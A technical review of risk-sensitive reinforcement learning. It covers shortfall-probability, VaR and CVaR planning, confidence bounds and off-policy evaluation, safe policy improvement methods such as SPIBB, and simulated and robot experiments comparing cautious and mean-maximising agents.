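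An agent that maximises the mean takes the 6 and then the 5, so it always ends with 11 and never reaches 12. If the action at the last step can't depend on the amount collected, the best chance of reaching 12 is 50%, from tossing the coin and then taking the sure 5. Keeping track of the amount still needed raises this chance to 70%, but the mean is then 10 instead of 11, and there is a 30% chance of ending with only 4.

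The objective ignores the size of a shortfall. An agent with 1 would need 11 more, which neither action can provide, so it would be indifferent between them. A designer can break such ties in favour of the higher mean, or minimise the expected shortfall instead. The same extended state works for the expected shortfall if the final penalty is the amount still needed. With 4 collected, the sure 5 leaves the agent 3 short and the gamble leaves it 4.8 short on average, so an agent minimising expected shortfall takes the sure 5.

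Bäuerle and Rieder showed in 2014 that recording the accumulated reward in the state works for expected utility in general. This covers a random baseline, as long as its return is independent of the agent's. Suppose the baseline returns 12 or 8 with equal chance. The agent with 4 should now take the sure 5, because its total of 9 has a 50% chance of at least matching the baseline, while the gamble succeeds only 40% of the time. If the same chance events affect both returns, the state must also include the progress the baseline would have made under those events, which usually requires a simulator.

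The amount still needed can be any number, so in practice the agent often has to round it. Always rounding up is safe, because the calculated chance of success then never exceeds the true one. If every return lies in a known range, the agent can also stop tracking the amount once it leaves that range, because the outcome is then certain.

### Value at risk as a series of targets

The idea of a remaining target goes back at least to White in 1993. Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, use it to maximise VaR, a quantile of the total. A policy's VaR at level α is above λ exactly when its chance of a total of λ or less is below α. The agent can therefore compute the VaR of its current policy, then look for the policy with the lowest chance of a total at or below that value. If that chance is below α, the new policy has a higher VaR, and the agent repeats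 both steps with it. If not, the current policy is already the best.

In the same example with α = 0.4, the agent tries to maximise the level that more than 60% of totals reach. It starts with the policy that always ends with 11. The lowest possible chance of ending with 11 or less is 30%, which is below 40%, so the policy that achieves this minimum is better. Under that policy, 70% of totals reach 12, so the VaR is 12. The lowest possible chance of ending with 12 or less is 60%, which is above 40%, so the agent keeps this policy and stops.

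Xia and Pan prove that their algorithm finds the best policy after finitely many rounds. The policy needs no random choices, but its actions depend on the rewards collected so far. In tests with whole-number rewards, some with 50 or more steps, the algorithm was about as fast as a 2022 method by Li and colleagues, and its running time varied about 50 times less between random problems.

The paper's most striking speeds are for an easier problem, the VaR of the reward at a single step in the long run. This needs no extra state, because the agent can count how often the reward is at or below λ. With 1,000 states and 1,000 actions, the algorithm took 22 minutes, whereas solving the problem separately for every possible target would have taken an estimated 103 days. The same method scheduled a battery in a small power grid. Even with the best schedule, the grid had to buy at least 1.6 units of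 power in the worst 10% of cases. The paper leaves discounted returns to future work, although Li and colleagues had already treated them with a different kind of algorithm.

### Learning to arrive on time

An agent that doesn't know the environment's probabilities can learn in the extended state space by trial and error. *R2L* (Farhi, 2025) shows that ordinary algorithms such as Q-learning can maximise the probability that the return reaches a threshold once the state includes the remaining return.

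Farhi's test problem is to find a route through a street grid with random travel times and arrive within a time budget. On a 5 × 5 grid, the agent learned to go down from the central junction when it had less than about 17 units of time left, and right when it had more. He interprets the downward route as shorter but riskier. In another calculation, the chance of arriving on time was 36% with a budget of 80 and 84% with a budget of 90, so leaving slightly earlier helps a lot. Training a neural network version took 44 minutes on a 10 × 10 grid and 16.5 hours on a 60 × 60 grid. The experiments don't compare the learned routes with those of an agent that minimises average travel time.

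The discounting in this method is wrong for its stated purpose. The recursion multiplies the later probability of success by γ but doesn't divide the remaining return by γ, so it is exact only when γ is 1. The experiments use γ = 0.99, so for a route with eight links the learned value is about 0.92 times the true probability. This biases the agent slightly towards routes with fewer links.

### Smoothed quantiles

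*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian, 2026) also covers the case where probabilities are unknown, but its method doesn't track the remaining return. A quantile can jump when an estimated probability changes slightly. If a payoff of 0 has a probability of 49%, the median may be 10, but at 50% the median is 0. The paper therefore replaces the quantile with an average of the quantiles just below it, over an interval that narrows as data accumulate.

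Before each episode, the agent considers every set of transition probabilities consistent with its data and plans for the most favourable one. The exact planner avoids the step-by-step error by storing every return distribution that some policy could achieve from each state and choosing between them only at the starting state.

The paper bounds the regret, which is the total difference over all episodes between the best achievable quantile and the quantile of the policy used. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound is of order

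$$e^{\tau/\rho} + H^2\sqrt{SAT}$$

for the quantile at level τ, with S states, A actions, H steps and T episodes. For each policy, one takes the gap between τ and the probability of a return below that policy's quantile, and ρ is the smallest of these gaps. The average loss per episode goes to zero as T grows, but the first term can be enormous. For the median with ρ = 0.01, it is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Some dependence on ρ is unavoidable, since the paper also proves that in some problems every algorithm has a regret of at least order (H/ρ)√(AT).

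The exact planner is too slow to use, so the experiment used one that keeps a single distribution per state and picks the action with the best score at each step. The task was to sell an asset within ten periods. The first offer was 5, and each later offer was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 24. Over 2,000 episodes, the total gap between the agent's median and a reference value was 1.15, compared with 9.13 for UCBVI, a standard algorithm that maximises the mean, and over 100 for the other methods.

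But the simplified planner makes the error described at the start of this section. No reward arrives before the sale, so the amount still needed to reach a given target never changes, and the best plan is to wait for an offer that meets the target. In the last period, the agent takes whatever it is offered. The table compares the learned policies with this rule.

| Quantile to maximise | Lowest first offer the learned policy accepts | Best fixed target | Chance of ending below that target |
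|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 | 19 | 8.5% |
| 50% | 22 | 23 | 47% |
| 90% | 24 | 24 | 69% |

An agent that maximises the 10% quantile should turn down a first offer of 14, because holding out for 19 leaves only a (19/25)⁹ = 8.5% chance of ending with less than 19. An agent that maximises the median should turn down 22 and hold out for 23. The small reported gap from the reference value doesn't seem to reflect this loss. The search that produced the reference value also discarded many distributions, so it probably missed the better policy too.

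### How hard are these problems?

The extended state is practical only if the number of possible totals is manageable. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 100, 50 steps can produce at most 5,001 different totals. But if each step has its own pair of arbitrary rewards, 50 steps can produce up to 2⁵⁰ totals, about a quadrillion.

In *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* (2011), Xu and Mannor proved that maximising the probability of reaching a target is NP-hard. They also gave a pseudo-polynomial algorithm, whose running time grows with the size of the numbers in the problem and not only with their digit count, so it is fast when rewards are small whole numbers. Even checking a given policy can be difficult. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues prove that deciding whether a quantile of the return is at or below a given level is PP-hard, and therefore at least as hard as any problem in NP.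 Their proof needs only two states and one action, so the difficulty comes entirely from adding up the rewards.

Planning with a limit on variance can be even harder. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the highest mean reward under such a limit is NP-hard in some cases and strongly NP-hard in others. Strongly NP-hard problems remain hard even when all the numbers are small, so rounding the rewards doesn't help. The mean and the mean square of the total reward are ordinary expected values once the state includes the reward so far. But the variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean, and the square of the mean depends on the whole policy at once and can't be split into separate terms for each outcome. More than a decade later, *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still described the finite-horizon problem as lacking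 an efficient method.

*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) shows that, without extending the state, dynamic programming can exactly optimise only generalised means. The result covers tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, and it holds even if the agent learns full return distributions. To compute a generalised mean, one applies a function to each possible return, averages the results and then applies the inverse function. According to the summary in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), the only functions that qualify, apart from rescaled versions, are the identity, which gives the ordinary mean, and exponentials. If the agent records its reward so far, dynamic programming can optimise any expected utility in the same setting.

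The example shows why so few objectives qualify. Without a record of past rewards, the agent must make the same choice at the last step whether it has collected 7 or 4. This is harmless only if adding a fixed amount to every option never changes which option is best. The mean and the exponential utility have this property, but the chance of reaching 12 does not.

### Exponential utility and Chernoff bounds

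Howard and Matheson derived the recursion for exponential utility in 1972. An exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the reward just received becomes a factor:

$$W(s) = \min_a E\big[e^{-\beta R}\,W(S')\big],$$

where β > 0 is the aversion to risk and W equals 1 at the end. The utility is −(1/β) ln W. This takes about as much work as planning for the mean. With discounting, β must shrink by a factor of γ at every step, so the agent becomes less risk-averse about later rewards and its policy depends on the time as well as the state.

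The exponential utility doesn't directly give a shortfall probability, but Chernoff's inequality links the two. Moldovan and Abbeel use this link in *Risk Aversion in Markov Decision Processes via Near-Optimal Chernoff Bounds* (2012). They work with costs. For returns, their method finds the level

$$b = \max_{\lambda > 0}\Big[\max_\pi U_\lambda(G) - \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}\Big],$$

where U_λ is the exponential utility with risk aversion λ. This is the entropic value at risk from the previous section, so the chance of a return of b or less is at most δ. At δ = 1 the agent maximises the mean, and as δ approaches 0 it considers only the worst case. If returns are normal, b is the mean minus √(2 ln(1/δ)) standard deviations.

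For each λ, the agent solves an ordinary exponential-utility problem. Searching over λ is harder because there can be many local optima. However, Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the number of values to try grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the required precision. In their experiments, the whole calculation took about ten times as long as planning for the mean.

They tested it on air travel, using US flight-delay data from February 2011 and a model with 124,791 combinations of state and action. Between Shreveport in Louisiana and an airport in Puerto Rico, the plan with the shortest expected time took 12 hours 21 minutes on average but had an 8% chance of taking 22 hours. A more cautious plan had a 99% chance of taking less than 16 hours 19 minutes. Many pairs of airports offered a range of such plans, although some small airports had too few flights for caution to make much difference.

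The method improves a guarantee, not the shortfall probability itself. In the earlier example, it takes the sure 6 and the sure 5 for every δ, because this policy has no risk and no other has a higher mean. So it never reaches the target of 12, although another policy would reach it with 70% probability.

### Two ways to plan for CVaR

Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that CVaR can also be written as

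$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_b\Big\{\,b - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[\max(b-G,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The expectation is the expected shortfall below b, which an agent can minimise using the extended state. In 2011 Bäuerle and Ott turned this into a two-level planning method. The inner level finds the policy with the smallest expected shortfall for a given b, and the outer level searches for the best b.

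In Zhou and colleagues' game, with b = 90, the agent gambles at the first step and gambles again if it loses. Its total is below 90 only if it loses both gambles, which has a 1% chance and leaves it 110 short. The expected shortfall is therefore 1.1, and the score is 90 − 1.1/0.1 = 79, the true optimum. The outer search can miss the optimum because the score can have several peaks. At b = −10, the best policy is to take both sure losses, which scores −10, and slightly higher or lower values of b give lower scores. A search that started there and moved in small steps would stop at the wrong policy.

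In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed extending the state with a risk level, the fraction of worst outcomes that still matter, instead of the return the agent needs. Suppose the agent wants the CVaR over the worst half of all outcomes, and the next state is s1 or s2 with equal chance. The worst half may include all of the outcomes from s1 and none from s2, or the worst 10% from s1 and the worst 90% from s2. For a fixed policy, the CVaR is the lowest average over all such splits, and the split with that average sets the risk level for each next state.

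Hau and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that this goes wrong when the agent also chooses its actions. Suppose s2 always returns 0 and s1 offers two actions:

- The first always loses 10.
- The second loses 100 with probability 0.1 and gains 80 otherwise.

Whichever action the agent takes in s1, the worst half of all outcomes averages −10. The decomposition gives −2 because it lets the agent choose a different action for each way of splitting that half between s1 and s2. The agent takes the gamble, whose mean is 62, if all outcomes from s1 count, and the sure loss of 10 if only the worst 10% count. The least favourable split is then the worst 20% from s1, where both actions average −10, and the worst 80% from s2, which together average −2. No policy achieves −2, because the agent has to choose an action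 without knowing which split will be relevant. If the agent could avoid both states by accepting a certain loss of 5, it should do so, but it would refuse if it relied on the decomposition's value of −2.

In Hau and colleagues' example, the decomposition selects an action with an estimated CVaR of 100 and a true CVaR of 0. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) attributes the failure to this difference between a policy's calculated value and its actual CVaR, which it calls the CVaR evaluation gap. Tracking a probability level can work for VaR, as in the 2022 method of Li and colleagues. For CVaR, Bäuerle and Ott's method avoids the problem because the agent keeps track of how much return it still needs.

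## How sure can we be when the return distribution is estimated from limited data?

An agent rarely knows the exact probabilities that planning requires. It usually has to estimate them from a limited number of runs, which adds estimation uncertainty to the outcome randomness. Two claims about a new policy are then easy to confuse:

- The policy's average return is probably no worse than the baseline's.
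- The policy's next run will probably be no worse than the baseline.

An agent can be almost certain that an action is better than the baseline on average, even though the next try will probably do worse. Suppose action B pays 10 with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.1, while the baseline always pays 10.5. B's mean payoff is 11, and after 1,000 tries the standard error of its average payoff is about 0.095, so the mean is more than five standard errors above the baseline. Yet the next try has a 90% chance of falling short. Conversely, an action that pays 11 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1 beats the baseline 90% of the time, but its mean is only 10.1.

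### Counting shortfalls

The simplest way to estimate a shortfall probability is to run the policy n times and count the shortfalls. If the runs are independent and nothing changes between them, the count follows a binomial distribution, which gives an exact confidence interval. If action A falls short in 100 of 1,000 runs, the 95% interval for its shortfall probability is about 8.2% to 12.0%.

This interval is valid only for a baseline chosen before looking at the data. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality covers every baseline at once. With probability at least 1 − δ,

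$$\sup_b \big|\hat F_n(b) - F(b)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where F(b) is the probability of a return of b or less and F̂ₙ(b) is the fraction of the n runs with such a return. At n = 1,000 and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 0.043. The interval for A is therefore 5.7% to 14.3%, which is wider, but the designer may now pick the baseline after seeing the results. Narrowing the band to ±0.01 takes about 18,400 runs.

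The band also gives lower bounds on quantities such as the mean, VaR and CVaR, calculated from the worst distribution that fits inside it. That distribution puts 4.3% of the probability on the lowest possible return. If A's returns can't be negative, its CVaR over the worst 10% is at least 1.1, compared with an estimate of 2. If a return of −1,000 is conceivable, the bound drops to about −428 with the same data.

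### Rare failures

A band of ±0.043 is of little use for estimating the probability of a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (2024) derives a band that is narrower where the probability is close to 0 or 1. For a single baseline fixed in advance, the binomial calculation is simpler. If the failure probability is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below 5% when p is more than about 3/n.

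| Number of runs | Width of the DKW band | Upper limit if no run failed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.136 | 3% |
| 1,000 | ±0.043 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | ±0.014 | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | ±0.004 | 0.003% |

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a carmaker that considers one accident worse than the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To justify selling the car, the carmaker would have to test it for at least 100 million miles, and for about 300 million without an accident to be 95% confident.

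They found the same problem in a simulated humanoid robot that had trained for 300,000 episodes and fell about once in 110,000. A robot with that failure rate has a 37% chance of passing 110,000 random tests without a fall. To find falls sooner, they trained a network to predict them from the starting position, using data from earlier versions of the robot, which fell more often. Testing the positions that the network rated most dangerous exposed a fall after a median of 33 episodes. In a driving simulator, the method cut the median number of episodes needed to find a crash from 1,000 to 5.

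Tests that concentrate on dangerous positions overstate the failure rate, so the researchers weighted each failure by how often its starting position came up in ordinary use relative to the tests. The estimate is right on average even if the predictor is poor, as long as the tests can include every position where the robot might fall. But a poor predictor makes the estimate noisier, and the method may miss kinds of failure that the earlier versions never showed.

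Stopping the tests as soon as the results look good is another source of error. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) shows that an interval designed for a fixed number of runs loses its guarantee if the tester keeps recalculating it and stops when satisfied. In the worst case, the final interval is certain to exclude the true value. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals built so that, with the chosen probability, every one of them contains the true value, so the tester can stop at any time. The paper's tool, which uses these sequences, needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best.

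No amount of testing can rule out an event of arbitrarily small probability. This matters most over an unlimited horizon. If a coin has landed tails every time so far, the chance of ever getting heads in unlimited flips is 0 if heads is impossible, but 1 if it is merely rare. Kueffner and colleagues therefore assume that the agent knows which transitions are possible, or at least a minimum probability for those that are.

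### Using another policy's data

Running an untested policy thousands of times may be expensive or dangerous. Off-policy evaluation estimates its returns from runs of another policy. The standard technique is importance sampling, which multiplies each logged run by the weight

$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where π is the new policy and β is the one that collected the data. The weight is how many times more likely the new policy was to make the same choices.

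Suppose a policy chooses A with probability 0.2, and in 1,000 runs it took A 200 times and B 800 times. To evaluate a policy that always takes A, we give each run with A a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each run with B a weight of 0. If 20 of the runs with A had a return of 2, below the baseline, the estimated shortfall probability is 5 × 20/1,000 = 10%. The standard error of this estimate is about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.95 if all 1,000 runs had taken A.

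The noise grows quickly with the number of decisions. If the old policy tosses a coin between two actions at each of ten steps and the new policy always takes the first action, only one logged run in 1,024 is usable, and its weight is 1,024. The agent would learn about as much from 10,000 logged runs as from ten runs of the new policy.

Large weights can also make ordinary confidence bounds useless. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, illustrate this with 100,000 runs of a simplified mountain-car task, in which a weak car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Unweighted returns were between 0 and 1, and the average weighted return was 0.191. The largest weighted return in the data was about 316, but the largest possible one was over a billion.

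| Method | 95% lower bound on the mean return |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality (uses the range) | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality (uses the range and sample variance) | −129,703 |
| Anderson's inequality (uses the DKW band) | 0.055 |
| Thomas and colleagues | 0.154 |

Their method caps each weighted return at a level c. This can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also valid for the true mean. It uses a twentieth of the data to choose c, here about 100, and the rest to calculate the bound. The runs must be independent, but they can come from different policies. The bound can still be very loose. In a comparison in *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020), it stayed close to zero at every sample size, and the paper notes that a tight bound may take ten million runs.

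### Testing a policy before accepting it

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned the lower bound into a rule for replacing a policy. The user sets a minimum average return and a permitted error rate δ. The algorithm then does the following:

1. It puts a fifth of the logged runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. It uses the training set to find one promising policy.
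3. It uses the test set to calculate a lower bound on that policy's mean return.
4. It returns the policy if the bound is at least the required minimum, and otherwise reports that it found no solution.

Testing only one policy on the reserved data keeps the error rate at δ. If the algorithm tested two policies on the same data and accepted either, the error rate could be as high as 2δ.

On the mountain-car task with δ = 0.05, the algorithm found improvements from 900 runs, or from 400 when it also used cross-validation to limit how far the new policy could move from the old one. An incremental version that used an approximate bound based on resampling the data needed as few as 50 runs. Its error rate was below 0.6% on this task, and it made no errors on a small grid or in a simulation of online advertising built from real data.

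The guarantee limits the chance that a run returns a bad policy to δ, counting runs that return nothing. At δ = 0.05, an algorithm that returns a policy in only 5% of runs could return a bad one each time and still meet the guarantee. The risk also grows with repeated use. The original paper put the chance of at least one bad policy over many rounds at no more than 2δ, but *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to kδ for k rounds. With the same δ, the risk over ten rounds could be as high as 50%.

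In the experiments, the required minimum was an estimate of the old policy's mean return, and the guarantee doesn't cover errors in that estimate. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) avoids this by calculating a lower bound on the difference between the new policy's mean return and the baseline's. Its method is for one-step choices between two options, and when it abstains, the baseline policy decides the case. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time.

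All these tests concern the mean. With enough data, they would accept B as a replacement for the certain 10.5.

### Falling back on the baseline where data are thin

An agent that trains on a fixed dataset tends to overrate actions that rarely appear in it. For example, an action that was tried only once and happened to go well can look like the best choice. According to *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026), the agent has to extrapolate the values of rare actions, and Bellman backups then spread the errors to other states.

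*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposed SPIBB, an algorithm that changes the baseline policy only where there is enough data. If the data contain fewer than N examples of an action in a given state, the new policy takes that action as often as the baseline does. Suppose the baseline takes three actions with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the last has too few examples. The new policy keeps that action at 20% and gives the other 80% to whichever of the first two has the higher estimated value.

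The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}} \;-\; \text{estimated improvement}.$$

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and V_max is the largest possible absolute value of a return. The theorem assumes a finite MDP, a known baseline policy and data collected with that baseline.

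The formula gives very weak guarantees in practice. The main experiment had 25 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and returns of at most 1. With N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the first term of ζ is about 128, and reducing it to 0.1 would take an N of about 33 million. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which combines safe policy improvement with restrictions on unsafe actions, also notes that such guarantees need a lot of data for every state and action.

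The evidence that SPIBB is safe therefore comes mainly from experiments. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random datasets on a 5 × 5 grid, where the baseline's expected return was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. They trained a policy on each dataset and averaged the expected returns of the worst 1% of policies. Ordinary training beat the baseline on average but quite often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even from very large datasets. The average for SPIBB's worst 1% stayed at or above the baseline except with a low N and only ten runs of data. This test measures only estimation uncertainty because it scores each policy by its expected return, so a policy with a good score could still have many bad runs.

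SPIBB is most useful when the baseline is already good. In randomly generated environments with a poor baseline, ordinary training was safe and did better on small datasets. With a very good baseline, only the SPIBB algorithms avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of cases. On a simulated helicopter task, standard DQN did much worse than the baseline, while a neural network version of SPIBB with N of at least 8 improved both the mean and the average over the worst 10% of training runs.

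Another cautious approach is to choose the policy with the highest lower confidence bound. If one policy has an estimated mean of 12 ± 5 and another has 11 ± 1, the agent picks the second, because its lower bound is 10 and the first policy's is 7. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022) prove in *Policy learning "without" overlap* that, for one-step decisions with known action probabilities, this works well as long as the data cover the best policy's choices. Poor coverage of other actions does no harm, because the wide intervals reduce the lower bounds of policies that choose them.

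### Bounding the whole distribution

To limit the chance that the next run falls short, an agent needs bounds on the return distribution. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, obtain them from another policy's data by applying the importance weights to the cumulative distribution:

$$\hat F_\pi(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{G_i \le b\}.$$

This calculation gave the 10% for action A. The estimate is right on average for every b, but it can exceed 1. If 250 of the 1,000 logged runs had happened to take A, the weights would have added up to 1,250 and the estimated probabilities to 1.25.

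The DKW inequality doesn't apply directly, because it assumes that every run counts equally and comes from the same distribution. Chandak and colleagues instead calculate a confidence interval at each of several chosen returns and divide the permitted error δ among the intervals. These intervals also give bounds at all other returns, because a cumulative probability never falls as the return rises. For example, if the chance of a return of 9 or less is at most 12%, the chance of 8 or less is also at most 12%.

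The resulting band gives bounds on the mean, variance, quantiles and CVaR that hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. It requires independent runs, known action probabilities and data in which every action the new policy might take had a reasonable chance of occurring. It doesn't require the agent to observe the full state. But because the estimates use importance sampling, their variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

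Chandak and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of diabetes treatment, a recommendation system and a grid world. The bounds on the mean were competitive with those from the specialised method of Thomas and colleagues. The bounds on the variance often needed a tenth as much data as a method designed for the variance alone. Bounds on the variance and CVaR took more data to tighten than bounds on the median, because they depend on rare outcomes. Resampling gave much tighter intervals, but without the guarantee.

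### Treating the environment as unknown

A Bayesian agent represents its uncertainty about the environment as a probability distribution, which it updates as data arrive. Suppose it starts by treating every value as equally likely for the chance that A pays 2. If five tries all pay 12, it estimates that chance at 1/7, or 14%, and gives a 5% probability to values above 39%. If 50 out of 500 tries pay 2, it estimates the chance at about 10% and gives a 5% probability to values above 12.5%.

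The 14% is the agent's probability that the next try will fall short. It combines both kinds of uncertainty, which can hide a useful distinction. Suppose a third action might always return 12, or might return 2 one time in five and 12 otherwise, and the agent considers these equally likely. Its chance of falling short on the next try is 10%, the same as A's. But a few dozen tries would probably reveal which case is true, whereas A's chance would stay at 10% however much data the agent collected.

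Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, keep the two apart by using two risk measures. An inner measure ρ deals with outcome randomness for each possible set of transition probabilities p, and an outer measure β deals with the uncertainty about p. For costs, the recursion for a fixed policy is

$$V(s) = \beta_p\big[\rho_p\big(C + \gamma V(S')\big)\big],$$

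where C is the next cost. In their example, a policymaker wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but doesn't know the income distribution. The inner measure is the average income of that 5% under each plausible distribution, and the outer measure averages the result over the worst half of those distributions. If the agent in the previous example uses the mean as its inner measure and the worst half of the possibilities as its outer one, the third action scores 10 and A scores 11. Only A then beats the baseline of 10.5.

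Their algorithm alternates between updating the probabilities and recalculating the values. They prove that it converges to a nearly optimal policy for the training environment, assuming finitely many states and actions, a known cost function and coherent risk measures. They also report advantages over existing methods in two small experiments and an option-hedging task. As with other nested objectives, the score doesn't directly give the chance that the total return falls below a baseline.

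### When the environment changes or the reward is wrong

These guarantees assume that the future resembles the data. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantee is only approximate if the environment changes, and note that companies often retrain their advertising policies daily for this reason.

Chandak and colleagues show that if the environment changes but no cumulative probability changes by more than ε, the guarantee still holds after the designer widens the band by ε on each side. With ε = 0.05, an upper limit of 12% on the shortfall probability becomes 17%. However, the designer can't determine ε from data collected in the old environment.

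When change is gradual, one method fits a trend to past results and forecasts the next return distribution. In a test on a recommendation system, users' interests drifted over 1,000 episodes. When the drift was fast, bounds that ignored it could be badly wrong, while the forecast bounds were wider but more accurate. The forecasts are approximate and depend on the trend continuing.

A wrong reward causes a different problem, because all the bounds apply to the reward recorded in the data. In the advertising example, the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. If an advertisement gets clicks by misleading people, more data will only make the estimate of its click rate more precise.

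A known limit on the error also helps. If the recorded return is never more than e above the true one, the chance of a true return below b is at most the chance of a recorded return below b + e. For A and a baseline of 10.5, an error of up to 1 leaves this upper bound at 10%, because A's usual payoff of 12 is still above 11.5. An error of up to 2 raises the bound to 100%, because 12 is below 12.5. Small errors at each step can add up to this much, since at γ = 0.9 an error of 0.2 in every reward can change the return by 2.

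A designer who later corrects the reward function can reuse the same runs if the log contains enough detail to recalculate the rewards. The importance weights don't change, because they depend only on the policies' action probabilities.

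## Do risk-sensitive agents have fewer bad outcomes in practice?

Risk-sensitive agents have fewer bad outcomes in most published comparisons, although nearly all of these took place in simulation. The effect on average return varies widely. Caution reduced a satellite-inspection planner's average return by a quarter, while a cautious walking robot had a higher return than an ordinary one on a ramp that neither had trained on.

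### Inspecting satellites

Abdin (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained a planner for a spacecraft that inspects targets in low Earth orbit. Each simulated mission lasts 25 days and has five targets, including the one where the spacecraft starts. At each step the agent chooses the next target from those it still has time to reach, and it can't stop while any remain. Each target is worth between 1 and 4 points. Some are high-risk, such as those that are tumbling. An attempt to inspect one of these has an 85% chance of earning an extra 2.5 points, but loses 8 points if it fails.

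A high-risk target worth 2.5 therefore returns either 5 or −8, with a mean of 3.05 and a variance of 21.5. An ordinary target of the same value always returns 2.5. If nothing else differs, an agent that maximises the mean picks the high-risk target. An agent that subtracts 0.1 times the variance from the mean scores the high-risk target at 0.9 and picks the ordinary one.

Abdin used QR-DQN, which learns quantiles of the return, and subtracted λ times the predicted variance from the predicted mean at every step. The results for the trained planners are averages over three training runs, all tested on the same 4,000 missions.

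| Planner | Mean return | Variance | Level that 90% of returns reach | Chance of a return below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of reachable target | 7.01 | 34.0 | −1.99 | 13.1% |
| Risk-neutral (λ = 0) | 8.96 | 42.3 | −1.21 | 12.9% |
| λ = 0.1 | 7.84 | 28.7 | 0.02 | 10.0% |
| λ = 0.3 | 6.66 | 20.2 | 2.42 | 7.5% |

The planner with the strongest penalty cut the chance of a negative return by about 40%, but its mean return was lower than that of random choice. An operator who deducts a fixed number of points for each mission with a negative return would prefer this planner to the risk-neutral one only if the deduction were above about 43 points, nearly five times the risk-neutral planner's average return.

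The result also depends on using zero as the baseline. If the baseline is instead the risk-neutral planner's return, a planner that passes over a high-risk target for an ordinary one of the same value does worse 85% of the time, because the high-risk inspection would have succeeded that often. The cautious planner loses points on fewer missions, but it probably does worse than the risk-neutral planner on most missions where their choices differ.

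Because there were only five targets, Abdin could also list every possible order of visits and calculate the highest mean return available at each level of variance. The best plan with a variance of 20.5 had an 11.6% chance of a negative return, compared with 7.5% for the learned planner with a variance of 20.2. According to Abdin, this is because the exact calculation minimises variance across all missions, including predictable differences between easy and hard ones, while the learned planner penalises only uncertainty about the mission it is on. A designer who wants fewer losses should therefore measure how often they occur instead of relying on the variance.

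### A walking robot on unfamiliar ground

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained a four-legged robot in simulation on flat ground and tested it in the real world. Their agents maximised the mean return subject to a lower limit on CVaR, the average return over the worst outcomes, which was the worst 25% for one agent and the worst 5% for another. The comparison agent used PPO, a standard algorithm that maximises the mean return. Each agent had 15 trials on each surface.

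| Surface | PPO | Worst 25% | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground: success rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flat ground: reward per second | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.05 |
| Ramp: success rate | 30% | 70% | 55% |
| Ramp: reward per second | 1.18 | 1.32 | 0.95 |
| Turf with hidden cones: success rate | 55% | 60% | 85% |
| Turf with hidden cones: reward per second | 1.09 | 1.14 | 1.01 |

On flat ground, the agent trained on the worst 25% of returns lost about 3% of its reward with no visible benefit. On the ramp, it succeeded more often than PPO and earned more reward. Caution can raise the mean return when conditions change, because CVaR also guards against errors in the assumed probabilities. Zeng and Dixit's simulations of eight disturbed environments fit this explanation. With noisy speed readings or delayed commands, the most cautious agent had nearly twice the mean return of PPO, but PPO did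 best in the two environments most like the training one.

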